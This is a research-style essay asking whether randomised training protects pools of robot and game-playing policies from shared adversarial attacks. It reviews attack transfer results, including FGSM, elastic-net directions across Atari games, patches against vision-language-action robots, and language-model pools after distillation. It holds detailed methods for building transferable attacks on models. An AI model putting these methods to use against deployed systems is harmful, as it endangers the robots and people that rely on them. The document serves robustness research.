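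For each image, the joint attack followed the average gradient of all the unbroken networks for 40 steps, from each of three random starts. A network counted as broken if its answer changed. SAR rose with the diversity of the pool, but the paper calls only the gap between the high-diversity pool and the other two at $\epsilon = 0.05$ substantial. The high-diversity pool kept its lead under larger perturbations. Varying the training alone appears to have raised SAR much less than varying the architecture as well.

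This is a discouraging hint for policies, because domain randomisation and ADR change the training environments but not the network's design. It is only a hint because convolutional networks suit images better than the simpler design does, so the high-diversity pool's advantage may come partly from better networks. The medium-diversity pool also varied several things at once, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the image distortions.

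In the shared-teacher experiment, the students were the networks in the high-diversity pool. They learned from 240,000 further digit images labelled by a larger network with 99.5% accuracy. On 1,000 test images, SAR fell even though the students' individual robustness held. Their different architectures were not enough to preserve the pool's earlier advantage once they shared a teacher.

The same paper measured language models before and after further training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and again after training on those of Claude Opus 4.6. These are the mean numbers of distinct attacks needed to break every model in a pool:

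| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1, then Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The overall fall was 47% of the pool for the six models and 29% for the eight. In a third pool, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced SAR for 85% coverage by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. Some of the fall in SAR therefore probably came from the models becoming individually less robust rather than more similar.

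None of the pools consists of control policies, so the results can't say which way varied environments would move SAR.

### The comparison the question needs

A direct test would train four groups of policies for the same robot. With floor friction as the only varying property and ten policies in each group, it might look like this:

| Group | Friction in training | Same for all ten policies? |
|---|---|---|
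| Narrow | 0.95 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Fixed wide | 0.5 to 1.5 from the start | Yes |
| ADR | Widens with performance until it reaches 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Separate | 0.95 to 1.05, plus a slice such as 0.5 to 0.6 | No, each policy has its own slice |

All 40 policies would use the same network design and learning algorithm but start from different random weights. The fixed wide group differs from the narrow group in the breadth of its training. The ADR group differs from the fixed wide group in the order of training and the time spent on each part of the range. In the separate group, the policies differ from one another in what they train on, but each one's training stays fairly narrow. They all also practise near normal friction, because a robot trained only on ice might fall on an ordinary floor even without an attack.

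If varied training removes shared weaknesses, attacks should break fewer policies in the fixed wide and ADR groups than in the narrow group, and the overlap should also shrink. If policies keep the same weaknesses however they are trained, the ratio of the success rate of transferred attacks to that of tailored attacks should be about equal in all four groups, even if both rates fall. If protection depends on differences between policies, the separate group should take the most attacks to break, although each of its policies may be as fragile as one from the narrow group.

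The groups would also need to be equally skilled when not under attack, which is hard to achieve. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020), policies for turning a block averaged 2.5 successful rotations after training in a calibrated simulator, 5.6 with fixed randomisation and 25.0 with ADR. An attack on the first group would seem very effective mainly because those policies drop the block even without one.

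Randomisation can also reduce skill. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots with random mass and friction and tested them across the same ranges. The average reward of a two-legged running robot fell from 5,659 to 3,864, apparently because the policy had specialised in slippery ground at the expense of other conditions. A hopping robot's average reward more than doubled, from 1,182 to 2,662.

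One remedy is to save many snapshots of each policy during training and compare those that perform equally well at normal friction. Another is to count only runs that succeed without the attack. Using both would be sensible, since a snapshot from halfway through ADR might be as skilled as a finished narrow policy before ADR has reached its full randomisation range.

Each group should then face *adaptive attacks*, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of that group's training and tuned against its policies. An attack tuned on narrow policies and reused on the others would make the others look more robust, and the resulting rise in SAR could be entirely spurious. The perturbation bound and computing budget should be the same for every group, and the search should include joint attacks on several policies and restart many times. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026)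 notes that one random start can understate the worst case, so it repeats its attack from five starts and keeps the lowest success rate.

That paper also gives some idea of how much luck affects results. Three policies trained by its method from different random starts had similar average success rates under attack (94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%), but their rates in the worst test condition for each varied more (72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%). So ten policies per group may well be too few to measure anything that depends on worst cases.

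### The nearest existing studies

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have run this comparison, or even the part limited to the narrow and fixed wide groups. Existing work tends to vary the training or measure transfer, but not both. Shi and colleagues and *Keep on Going* (2025) attacked robot policies trained with domain randomisation, and *Network Randomization* (2019) used FGSM on agents trained with randomly altered images. They measured how well such policies withstand an attack, not how many of them fail to the same one.

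Studies of transfer have usually not varied the environments. Huang and colleagues varied the starting weights and the learning algorithm. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes an object that misleads camera-guided robots and reports tests of it on policies with different image-processing networks. There is less evidence on how adversarial policies transfer. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves transfer between victims trained with different algorithms to future work.

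Vinitsky and colleagues came closest. They trained some policies with domain randomisation, some with no disturbances and some against learned adversaries that could add disturbances to the robot's actions. They then swapped adversaries between training runs, but only among the policies trained with adversaries, which left out the randomised ones. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against the adversary from any other run, while policies trained against three coped with the swaps. The swapped adversaries had also learned alongside a different policy, so they were weaker than attacks optimised against the finished policies would be.

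Filling part of this gap should be cheap. Vinitsky and colleagues released all their trained policies, with ten random starts for each method, and estimated that reproducing the whole paper would cost about $100. An experimenter could build attacks on their randomised and undisturbed policies and try each attack on all the other policies. This would give a first comparison of narrow and wide training, as long as the experimenter corrected for the large differences in skill.

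## The case that varied training reduces shared weaknesses

Without a direct comparison, the case that varied training protects a whole pool of policies rests on an argument with four premises.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Many attacks exploit patterns peculiar to one training environment. | Networks do learn such patterns, but it is unclear how many attacks depend on them. |
| Randomisation makes these patterns useless for earning reward. | This is a matter of arithmetic, and holds if the variation is wide enough. |
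| A policy therefore stops relying on them. | Experiments give mixed results. |
| An attack aimed at them then fails on every policy trained this way. | Researchers have tested this only with attacks built on the policy under attack. |

An invented example shows how the argument is meant to work. The walking robot estimates its sideways lean, $y$, as a weighted sum of two readings. The first, from a tilt sensor, equals $y$ plus random noise whose variance is a quarter that of $y$. The second equals $cy$, where $c$ is a property of the simulator. It follows the lean only because of a quirk in how the simulator models the feet. Training finds the weights with the smallest average squared error.

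| Value of $c$ in training | Weight on the tilt sensor | Weight on the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | 0.80 | 0 |

If $c$ never varies, the quirk gives the lean exactly and the robot ignores its tilt sensor. Anyone who can alter the quirk's reading then controls the robot's estimate of its lean. If $c$ is negative as often as positive, the best weight on the quirk is zero, and the same attack has no effect on any policy trained this way. Varying $c$ only between 0.5 and 1.5 isn't enough, because the policy still gives the quirk three times the weight of the tilt sensor.

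An attacker can still mislead the policy that ignores the quirk by altering the tilt sensor's reading, which moves the policy's estimate by 0.80 times the change. The argument therefore doesn't apply to attacks on readings that the policy needs.

Networks do learn quirks of this kind. In one test in *Network Randomization*, an image classifier trained on bright dogs and dark cats, then had to classify dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 40.3%, worse than guessing.

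It is less clear that attacks depend on the quirks of one simulator. In *Beyond the Patch*, the attackers varied the simulated lighting while they optimised the texture of their misleading object. A physical copy still misled a real robot, though slightly less effectively. An attack that survives the move from simulation to reality can't depend much on those quirks. Attackers can also use randomisation to find patterns that work across varied conditions.

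### Policies can keep using patterns that earn nothing

Schott and colleagues describe domain randomisation as promoting invariance to features specific to one environment. But a policy can keep using a pattern that doesn't increase its reward, as long as using it doesn't reduce its reward either.

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can still depend on an irrelevant input after training that varies it. Their agents crossed a three-by-three grid with two equally good routes to the goal. Along with its position, each agent received a number, either 5 or −5, that had no effect on the task. After training with both values, agents took the same route for both only 86% of the time.

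The same researchers then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using images with different background colours. One agent saw only a white background in training, and another saw backgrounds drawn from half of all possible colours. The researchers measured each agent's dependence on colour by recolouring the background and recording how much the agent's estimate of future reward changed. The standard deviation across colours was 10.1 for the white-only agent and 6.2 for the randomised one, so plain randomisation removed roughly two-fifths of the dependence. The randomised agent still represented the same scenes quite differently in its last hidden layer on pink and green backgrounds, and its scores varied between colours from its training range.

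Slaoui and colleagues proposed penalising that difference directly. Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left\| f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s)) \right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\phi(s)$ is the scene $s$ with a random background colour, $f_\theta$ is the output of the last hidden layer, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent acts only in the white environment, and only the penalty uses the recoloured images. This *regularisation* cut the standard deviation to 3.7. It also worked on a car-racing task with backgrounds of any colour, where an agent trained with plain randomisation failed to learn.

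They also derived a guarantee. Let $K$ be the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the image, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward in one step. The expected returns $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ under two appearances $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ then satisfy

$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\phi_1 - \phi_2\|_\infty .$$

A policy with a small $K$ must therefore perform about equally well under both. The guarantee is loose, since $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. It also covers only the appearances in the randomised set, here single-colour backgrounds, whereas an observation attack can change every pixel separately. The randomised and regularised agents both did poorly on backgrounds darker than any in their training range. Slaoui and colleagues did not attack any of their agents.

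### Randomising a network's first layer

*Network Randomization* combines a similar penalty with a different source of variety, and it does include an attack. The method places an extra layer between the image and the policy, and redraws the layer's random weights at every training iteration. This scrambles colours and textures but largely preserves the layout of the scene. One time in ten, the layer leaves the image unchanged, because training only on scrambled images can make learning harder. The penalty encourages the policy to produce similar hidden features for the original and scrambled images. After training, the agent passes each image separately through ten random layers and averages the resulting action probabilities.

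The random layer made agents much less dependent on appearance. In CoinRun, a platform game, standard agents trained on one level succeeded 34.6% of the time when only the background style changed, compared with 78.1% for agents with the random layer. In a 3D maze in DeepMind Lab, a standard agent trained on 16 visual styles scored 218 in unfamiliar ones, while an agent trained on one style with the random layer scored 358. These results are averages of three runs that varied widely, but they suggest that a wide range of distortions can matter more than a few extra environments.

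The researchers then attacked each agent with FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the environments where it had trained. CoinRun scores are success rates in per cent, and DeepMind Lab scores are in points.

| Task | Agent | No attack | FGSM | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, one level | Standard | 100 | 61.5 | 38.5% |
| | Random layer | 100 | 88.0 | 12.0% |
| CoinRun, 500 levels | Standard | 96.2 | 77.4 | 19.5% |
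| | Random layer | 99.6 | 84.4 | 15.3% |
| DeepMind Lab | Standard | 352.5 | 163.5 | 53.6% |
| | Random layer | 368.0 | 184.0 | 50.0% |

The random layer helped a lot in the one-level version of CoinRun. In the other two tasks it reduced the loss by only about four percentage points, and the published scores have no error ranges, so those gains could be due to chance.

Under attack, the standard CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels lost about half as much of its score as the one trained on a single level. This fits the argument, because a pattern that works on one level is less likely to work on 500. However, the two agents also faced the attack on different levels, some of which may have left more room for error.

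### The limits of a one-step attack

Because FGSM takes only one large step, it can miss a nearby weakness. Suppose lowering one reading by 0.03 makes the walking robot step the wrong way, but lowering it by 0.06 makes it step the right way again. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, FGSM lowers the reading by the full 0.06 and misses the weakness, while an attack that takes small steps can find it. Training can therefore improve a policy's score under FGSM by making its responses more irregular, without removing the weakness.

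The agent also averages over ten random draws of its random layers, so an attacker who computes the gradient with different draws targets a slightly different function from the one that chooses the action. Averaging the gradient over many draws would make the attack more accurate.

*Defensive distillation*, proposed earlier as a general defence, trains one network to reproduce the output probabilities of another. This should smooth the first network's decisions and make small changes to the input less harmful. But Schott and colleagues report that networks trained this way remained vulnerable to more effective gradient attacks, and to attacks that don't use the target's gradient.

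A transferred attack belongs to the last group. FGSM may fail against a policy whose own gradient is misleading, while an attack built on a different policy with a more informative gradient succeeds. The scores in *Network Randomization* don't cover this case, because each attack was built on the same agent it was tested against.

Attacks may transfer more easily between policies trained with the same recipe. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested robot policies trained by imitating demonstrations, using attacks that each applied one fixed change to every input. The attacks generally did the most damage to policies trained with the same algorithm as the source policy. They did less damage to policies trained with other algorithms, but in most cases still more than random changes did. If reinforcement learning policies behave the same way, a pool trained entirely with one algorithm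 would be the easiest to attack by transfer, and randomising the environments would have to overcome that weakness.

### Policies that adapt to their environment

The assumption so far that a policy should ignore whatever varies makes sense for background colour but not for friction, since a robot needs to walk differently on ice. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) notes that a policy that behaves the same way everywhere tends to be overcautious when conditions vary widely. A policy can instead work out the current conditions while acting and adjust to them.

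Akkaya and colleagues proposed that ADR, which widens its ranges as the policy improves, produces this ability without anyone designing it in. Their policy has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, but its network has a limited size and can't store a separate solution for every environment if there are enough of them. They therefore expected the policy to learn a general procedure for identifying its current environment and adapting to it. They call this *emergent meta-learning*.

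Adaptation could protect a policy against some attacks. If an attacker adds the same error to a sensor throughout a run, the effect resembles bad calibration, which ADR included in training. A policy with memory might learn to correct for it. But adaptation also undermines the premise that policies stop relying on quirks. In the example of the leaning robot, a policy with memory could compare the two readings over several steps, infer whether $c$ is 1 or −1, and go back to using the quirk.

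The evidence that OpenAI's policy adapts is fairly strong. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy repeatedly flipped a Rubik's cube onto a different face. The first flip in a trial took between five and six seconds, and the time fell to about four seconds as the trial went on. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the researchers wiped the policy's memory, changed the physics or disabled a random joint. The next flips took longer or failed more often. Performance then improved again, though with a disabled joint it never returned to its normal level.

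They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the start of a run but exceeded 80% within a few seconds. Across four ADR policies for the simpler block task, accuracy rose with ADR entropy, from 68% with the narrowest randomisation to 83% with the broadest, although the broader policies had also trained for longer.

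On the physical robot, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, and covered the hand and cube with a blanket. They also poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances, but it completed several flips and rotations under each. The researchers did not count successes or run the same tests on a policy with less varied training, so the tests can't show how much ADR contributed. An attacker would search for disturbances that make the policy fail, but the researchers did not choose theirs this way.

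Adaptation may also be too slow to stop an attack. The policy's memory took almost five seconds, or about 60 decisions, to settle on an estimate of the cube's size. An observation attack can change at every decision, so the policy has nothing stable to identify.

An attacker might exploit the policy's memory by feeding it false evidence about its surroundings. The policy failed more often after a sudden change in physics than after losing its memory, and Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. But Schott and colleagues cite evidence that memory limits the harm from disturbing a single observation, because a policy with memory also draws on earlier ones. So memory might help against brief attacks but hurt against sustained deception. Neither possibility is strong evidence about shared weaknesses, since the same deception could work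 on all policies that learn to identify their surroundings from the same cues.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some results from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the argument, though none of them comes from a transferred attack on randomised policies.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trained policies with 20 algorithms, then tested the frozen policies under random noise, fixed changes to the environment and deliberate attacks. On a scale where 100 is a reference score for good performance, algorithms designed for robustness, including domain randomisation, outscored standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 points under the most severe.

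Domain randomisation ranked first when the disturbance affected the physics or delayed the robot's actions. When the disturbance affected observations or actions, the top method was training against a learned attacker that alters the policy's observations. This suggests that randomising the physics protects mainly against changes in the physics, and would help less against a transferred attack on observations. But the rankings combine deliberate attacks with other disturbances, and the two leading methods used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomisation.

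Language models that operate software tools provide better evidence that protection can extend beyond the variation in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with and without deliberate disturbances. The training with disturbances did not include runtime errors, yet it reduced the performance lost to them by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to keep retrying after a failure. Retrying makes sense after an accidental error, but it would achieve little against an attacker who can repeat the attack each time. The training also made no difference when the disturbance was a decoy tool with the same name as the right one.

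## The case that policies keep the same weaknesses

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers rely on patterns that help with the task but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. They called these *non-robust features*. Two networks trained separately for the same task will probably learn many of the same ones, because training strengthens whatever helps. An attack that reverses a shared pattern for one network then reverses it for the other too. This explanation of why attacks work and transfer differs from the one behind the argument for varied training, which assumes that many attacks exploit quirks of one environment.

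If the same is true of policies, they can share a weakness unrelated to a simulator's quirks. Randomising the simulator would remove that weakness only if it made the pattern behind it useless.

### Useful patterns that break easily

The formal definitions of Ilyas and colleagues cover a choice between two classes, with $y$ equal to 1 for one class and −1 for the other. For a robot, $y$ could stand for whether the ground ahead rises or falls. A feature $f$ is any function that turns the input $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as $y$, so that for some $\rho > 0$

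$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho .$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push this average below zero. The feature then points to the wrong class on average.

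An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. A robot's camera takes images of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is 0.001 brighter than normal if the ground ahead rises and 0.001 darker if it falls, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The brightness of one pixel gives the right answer 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.0005, and the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.002 in the direction opposite to the signal, a change far smaller than the noise in each pixel, the sign of the average is wrong 97.7% of the time.

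To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly until a standard network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. A person would see, for example, an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new networks were right 63.3% of the time when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. They still reached 43.7% when every class had its own fixed wrong label, so that all the visible evidence in training pointed to the wrong answer. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify normal photographs.

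The researchers also used these images to test transfer. They had altered the images using ResNet-50, a widely used network, and they trained five other network designs on them. The designs that learned most from the altered images were also the ones that ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often after normal training. This fits the view that attacks transfer through shared features, although five designs is a small sample.

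Ilyas and colleagues also showed that changing the training data alone can make networks more robust. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an *adversarially trained* network, one trained on inputs that an attack has altered. Networks given only ordinary training on the rebuilt images were significantly harder to attack. This is encouraging in principle for domain randomisation, which also changes only the training data. But the researchers needed a robust network to identify which features to keep, and random changes to friction or colour do not select features in this way.

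Proponents of the non-robust features theory don't claim that it explains every attack. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks on image classifiers that don't exploit such features and don't transfer. This exception is consistent with the theory that attacks transfer because models share non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a different point, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, it may be hard to stop a network from using the fragile version of a pattern without also losing the sturdy one.

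### Features that survive randomisation

When a policy trains in randomised environments, what counts is how useful a feature is on average across them. If $\xi$ is one draw of the environment's properties and $p(\xi)$ their distribution, that average is

$$\rho_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x) \mid \xi\right]\Big].$$

Randomisation makes a feature useless if this average falls to zero. The average does not depend on how easily a small change could reverse the feature, so randomisation can remove a robust feature and leave a fragile one.

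In the camera example, suppose training shifts the brightness of the whole image by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction. The average brightness then gives the right answer only 50.5% of the time, so a policy gains nothing by using it. The attack that reversed the average brightness no longer works on any policy trained this way.

Suppose instead that rising ground makes half the pixels brighter and the other half darker. A policy can detect rising ground by subtracting the average of one half from the average of the other, which cancels any shift in overall brightness. It will be right 97.7% of the time with or without randomisation, and in both cases an attacker can reverse the difference by changing each pixel by 0.002. Randomising the brightness might even make the policies in a pool more alike, because those that relied on average brightness would have to switch to the difference.

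Randomising the physics leaves many features of this kind intact. For example, ANYmal's gravity reading shows which way the robot is leaning, no matter how slippery the floor is.

### Early tests on game-playing policies

There was some reason to hope that policies would share fewer weaknesses than image classifiers, because a policy's actions determine what it sees in training, whereas two classifiers can learn from the same photographs. Huang and colleagues pointed out that even the random starting weights affect which situations a policy encounters, so two policies for the same game might rely on quite different features.

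"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (2017) tested whether attacks transfer between policies in four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, five policies were trained with each of three learning algorithms, from different random starts. The experiment kept up to three policies per combination of game and algorithm, all scoring within 80% of the best, and tried every pairing of source and target. Even attacks between algorithms did significant damage in most games, so the policies' different experiences had not given them separate weaknesses.

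The attack transferred especially well when it concentrated the same total change on a few pixels instead of changing every pixel slightly. For most combinations of game and algorithm, an attack of this kind built on a policy trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as one built on the target itself. In one example from Pong, the attack added a false ball below the real one. Any policy that plays Pong well has to follow the ball, which may explain why the attack transferred. The weakness comes from the task rather than from a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, since the attack changes a few pixels a great deal. Training on many versions of Pong would not remove the need to look for a ball.

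*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* reported in the same year that more than 70% of the perturbations made against one network also affected a second. The researchers trained the first network to play a simplified Pong and picked 100 situations at random from its stored experience. They attacked these with FGSM and with a method that alters the most influential pixels. The second network had a similar design and was trained on the same stored experience, starting from different random weights.

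That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two networks had learned from identical experience, which removes the main reason to expect policies to differ. The test also counted changes in individual decisions, and a policy can make a few bad decisions without losing a game. All the policies in both studies trained on a fixed version of each game, so the results show that these policies share weaknesses, but not whether varied training would remove them.

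### Attacks that carry over between games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, asked whether policies share weaknesses even when they have learned different games. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the mathematical description of an environment.) The study looks for *high-sensitivity directions*. A direction here is a pattern of changes to the input, which an attacker can make larger or smaller without altering its shape. If $R$ is a policy's return, $v$ is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some small $\epsilon$, adding $\epsilon v$ to every input greatly reduces the expected return,

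$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t + \epsilon v\right] \ll \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t\right],$$

while adding a random pattern of the same length makes almost no difference.

Korkmaz searched for these directions as follows:

1. Pick a random moment from a run of one game and compute a small change that makes the policy choose a worse action.
2. Scale this change to a fixed length.
3. Add the same scaled change to every input in a separate run, either of the same game or of a different one, and record the final score.

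To compare games with different scoring systems, Korkmaz converts each score to an *impact*:

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}} .$$

$\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the policy's normal score, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score under the attack, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is its score when it always takes the worst possible action. An impact of 0 means the attack did no harm, and 1 means it lowered the score to $\text{Score}_{\min}$. As a control, Korkmaz added Gaussian noise of the same length as the attack, and chose a length at which such noise has little effect.

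The study computed the changes in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the shortest change that works. The elastic-net method also penalises the total size of the pixel changes, so it tends to alter fewer pixels. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

| Game attacked | Noise | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, another game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, another game |
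|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.118 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.019 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

In all six games, elastic-net changes computed for a different game did far more damage than noise. But with the Carlini–Wagner method, changes from another game did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The weakness appears specific to one game most clearly in CrazyClimber, where the method worked extremely well with changes computed for that game and not at all with changes from another.

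Korkmaz's explanation is that the elastic-net method finds high-sensitivity directions more consistently, but there may also be a simpler reason. All the changes have the same overall length, so a method that alters fewer pixels has to alter each one more. On an input of 28,224 numbers, a change of length 1 moves each number by 0.006 if it is spread evenly over all of them, and by 0.1 if it is spread evenly over only 100. Gaussian noise is spread over the whole input, so it is a poor control for concentrated changes. A better control would apply the elastic-net changes to randomly chosen pixels. If that did similar damage, the policies would merely be sensitive to large changes in a few pixels.

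The way the attacks worked gives some support to the idea of shared features. In JamesBond, computing a new elastic-net change for every input had an impact of only 0.098, much less than repeating a single change throughout. The repeated change kept pushing the policy towards one action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the altered decisions switched to the same action, and the climber got stuck. Korkmaz argues that such a change activates a feature that the policy uses to choose that action.

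The theory of Ilyas and colleagues concerns networks that learn from similar data, so it less easily explains why a Pong policy should respond to a feature from CrazyClimber, a game it has never seen. Either the same pattern of pixels happens to be useful in both games, or something besides the data, such as the design of their networks, makes the policies respond alike. Korkmaz tried four variants of the network and training method on Pong, and attacks built on one had an impact of at least 0.966 on all of them. But all four belong to the same family of algorithms, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

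Korkmaz concludes that high-sensitivity directions are part of the learning environment and don't depend on the algorithm or network design. If policies share these directions even across Atari games, which differ far more than two versions of a simulated floor, varied training could be useless. But if the weaknesses come from the environment, changing the environment might remove them. Each policy in the study learned a single game, without randomisation. A policy trained on Pong and CrazyClimber together might have learned to ignore patterns that mean different things in the two games.

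### Sturdier networks with more in common

Adversarial training targets non-robust features directly, so if any method stops policies from sharing weaknesses, it should. Korkmaz built attacks on ordinary policies and used them against adversarially trained ones, which were trained to resist small input changes with the method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

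| Game attacked | Noise | Attack from an ordinary policy for the same game | Attack from an ordinary policy for another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The attacks on RoadRunner and Pong came from a different game, CrazyClimber. In Pong, an attack built on an ordinary CrazyClimber policy removed about two-thirds of the achievable score of a policy trained to resist attacks, while noise of the same length removed about 2%.

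Korkmaz takes this to mean that the two kinds of policy share exactly the same sensitive directions, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. Attacks from other games have 30% to 51% less impact than in the elastic-net results for ordinary policies, so adversarial training may have helped somewhat, although the comparison is rough because the source games and the method of attack may differ. The defended policies had also trained against small changes to each pixel, whereas Korkmaz limited only the overall length of the change, so some of the attacks may have altered individual pixels by more than the training covered.

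Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025) reported in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarial training can make an image classifier a better source of attacks. They adversarially trained 36 network designs and obtained an ordinary version of each. For the main comparison, they built attacks on four small designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 photographs. The table gives the share of attacked photographs that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

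| Attack built on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets when attackers used ordinary models as the source, but made them more vulnerable than ordinary targets when attackers used adversarially trained models. An attacker who can choose the source would pick an adversarially trained model, so replacing every model in a pool with a more robust one could make the pool easier to attack by transfer.

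Awad and colleagues think the reason is that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same features. In their example, a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Different networks are more likely to share a reliance on legs than on a particular texture. This explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures can't establish it for 36 designs.

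The transferred attacks were also much stronger than those the models had trained to resist, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 rather than 2. Direct attacks at just 5 levels pushed the accuracy of all 36 adversarially trained models below 25%, so some of the failures at 16 levels may reflect how little resistance the models had left. But this can't explain the whole result, because attacks of the same size built on ordinary models left the accuracy of those targets at 48.1%.

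Nobody seems to have checked whether domain randomisation, a different kind of training, has the same side effect, but the mechanism could be similar. A policy that has to cope with many environments can't rely on details specific to one. If that leaves only a few general features, independently trained policies may all rely on them.

### Robot models with broad training data

*Vision-language-action models*, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, allow a closer look at the effect of broad training. Most begin as a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large collections of images and text, which developers then train further on recordings of robots at work. One common collection, BridgeData V2, contains 60,096 recorded runs of 13 skills in 24 environments. These models learn mostly by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning, and their variety comes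 from collected data rather than from a randomised simulator. But their training covers a much wider range of scenes than that of a policy trained only on Pong.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one misleading patch, covering about 5% of the camera image, works on several robot-control models. They built one patch on each of two versions of OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One version was trained on simulated tasks and the other on BridgeData V2. They measured how often other models completed 40 simulated tasks with a patch in view.

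| Target | No patch | Patch from the simulation-trained source | Patch from the source trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w, one model trained on all four groups of tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, four models trained on one group each | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0, from a different family | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

Both kinds of OpenVLA-oft model descend from OpenVLA, and their success rates fell sharply. The generalist, which was trained on all four groups of tasks, did worse than the four specialists. This may be partly because the simulation-trained source was trained on one of those groups, so it had more in common with the generalist than with three of the specialists. But the generalist also did worse against the patch from the source trained on real recordings, which was trained on none of the four groups. With only one generalist,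 this is weak evidence that broader training makes a model more vulnerable, but there is no sign that it helps.

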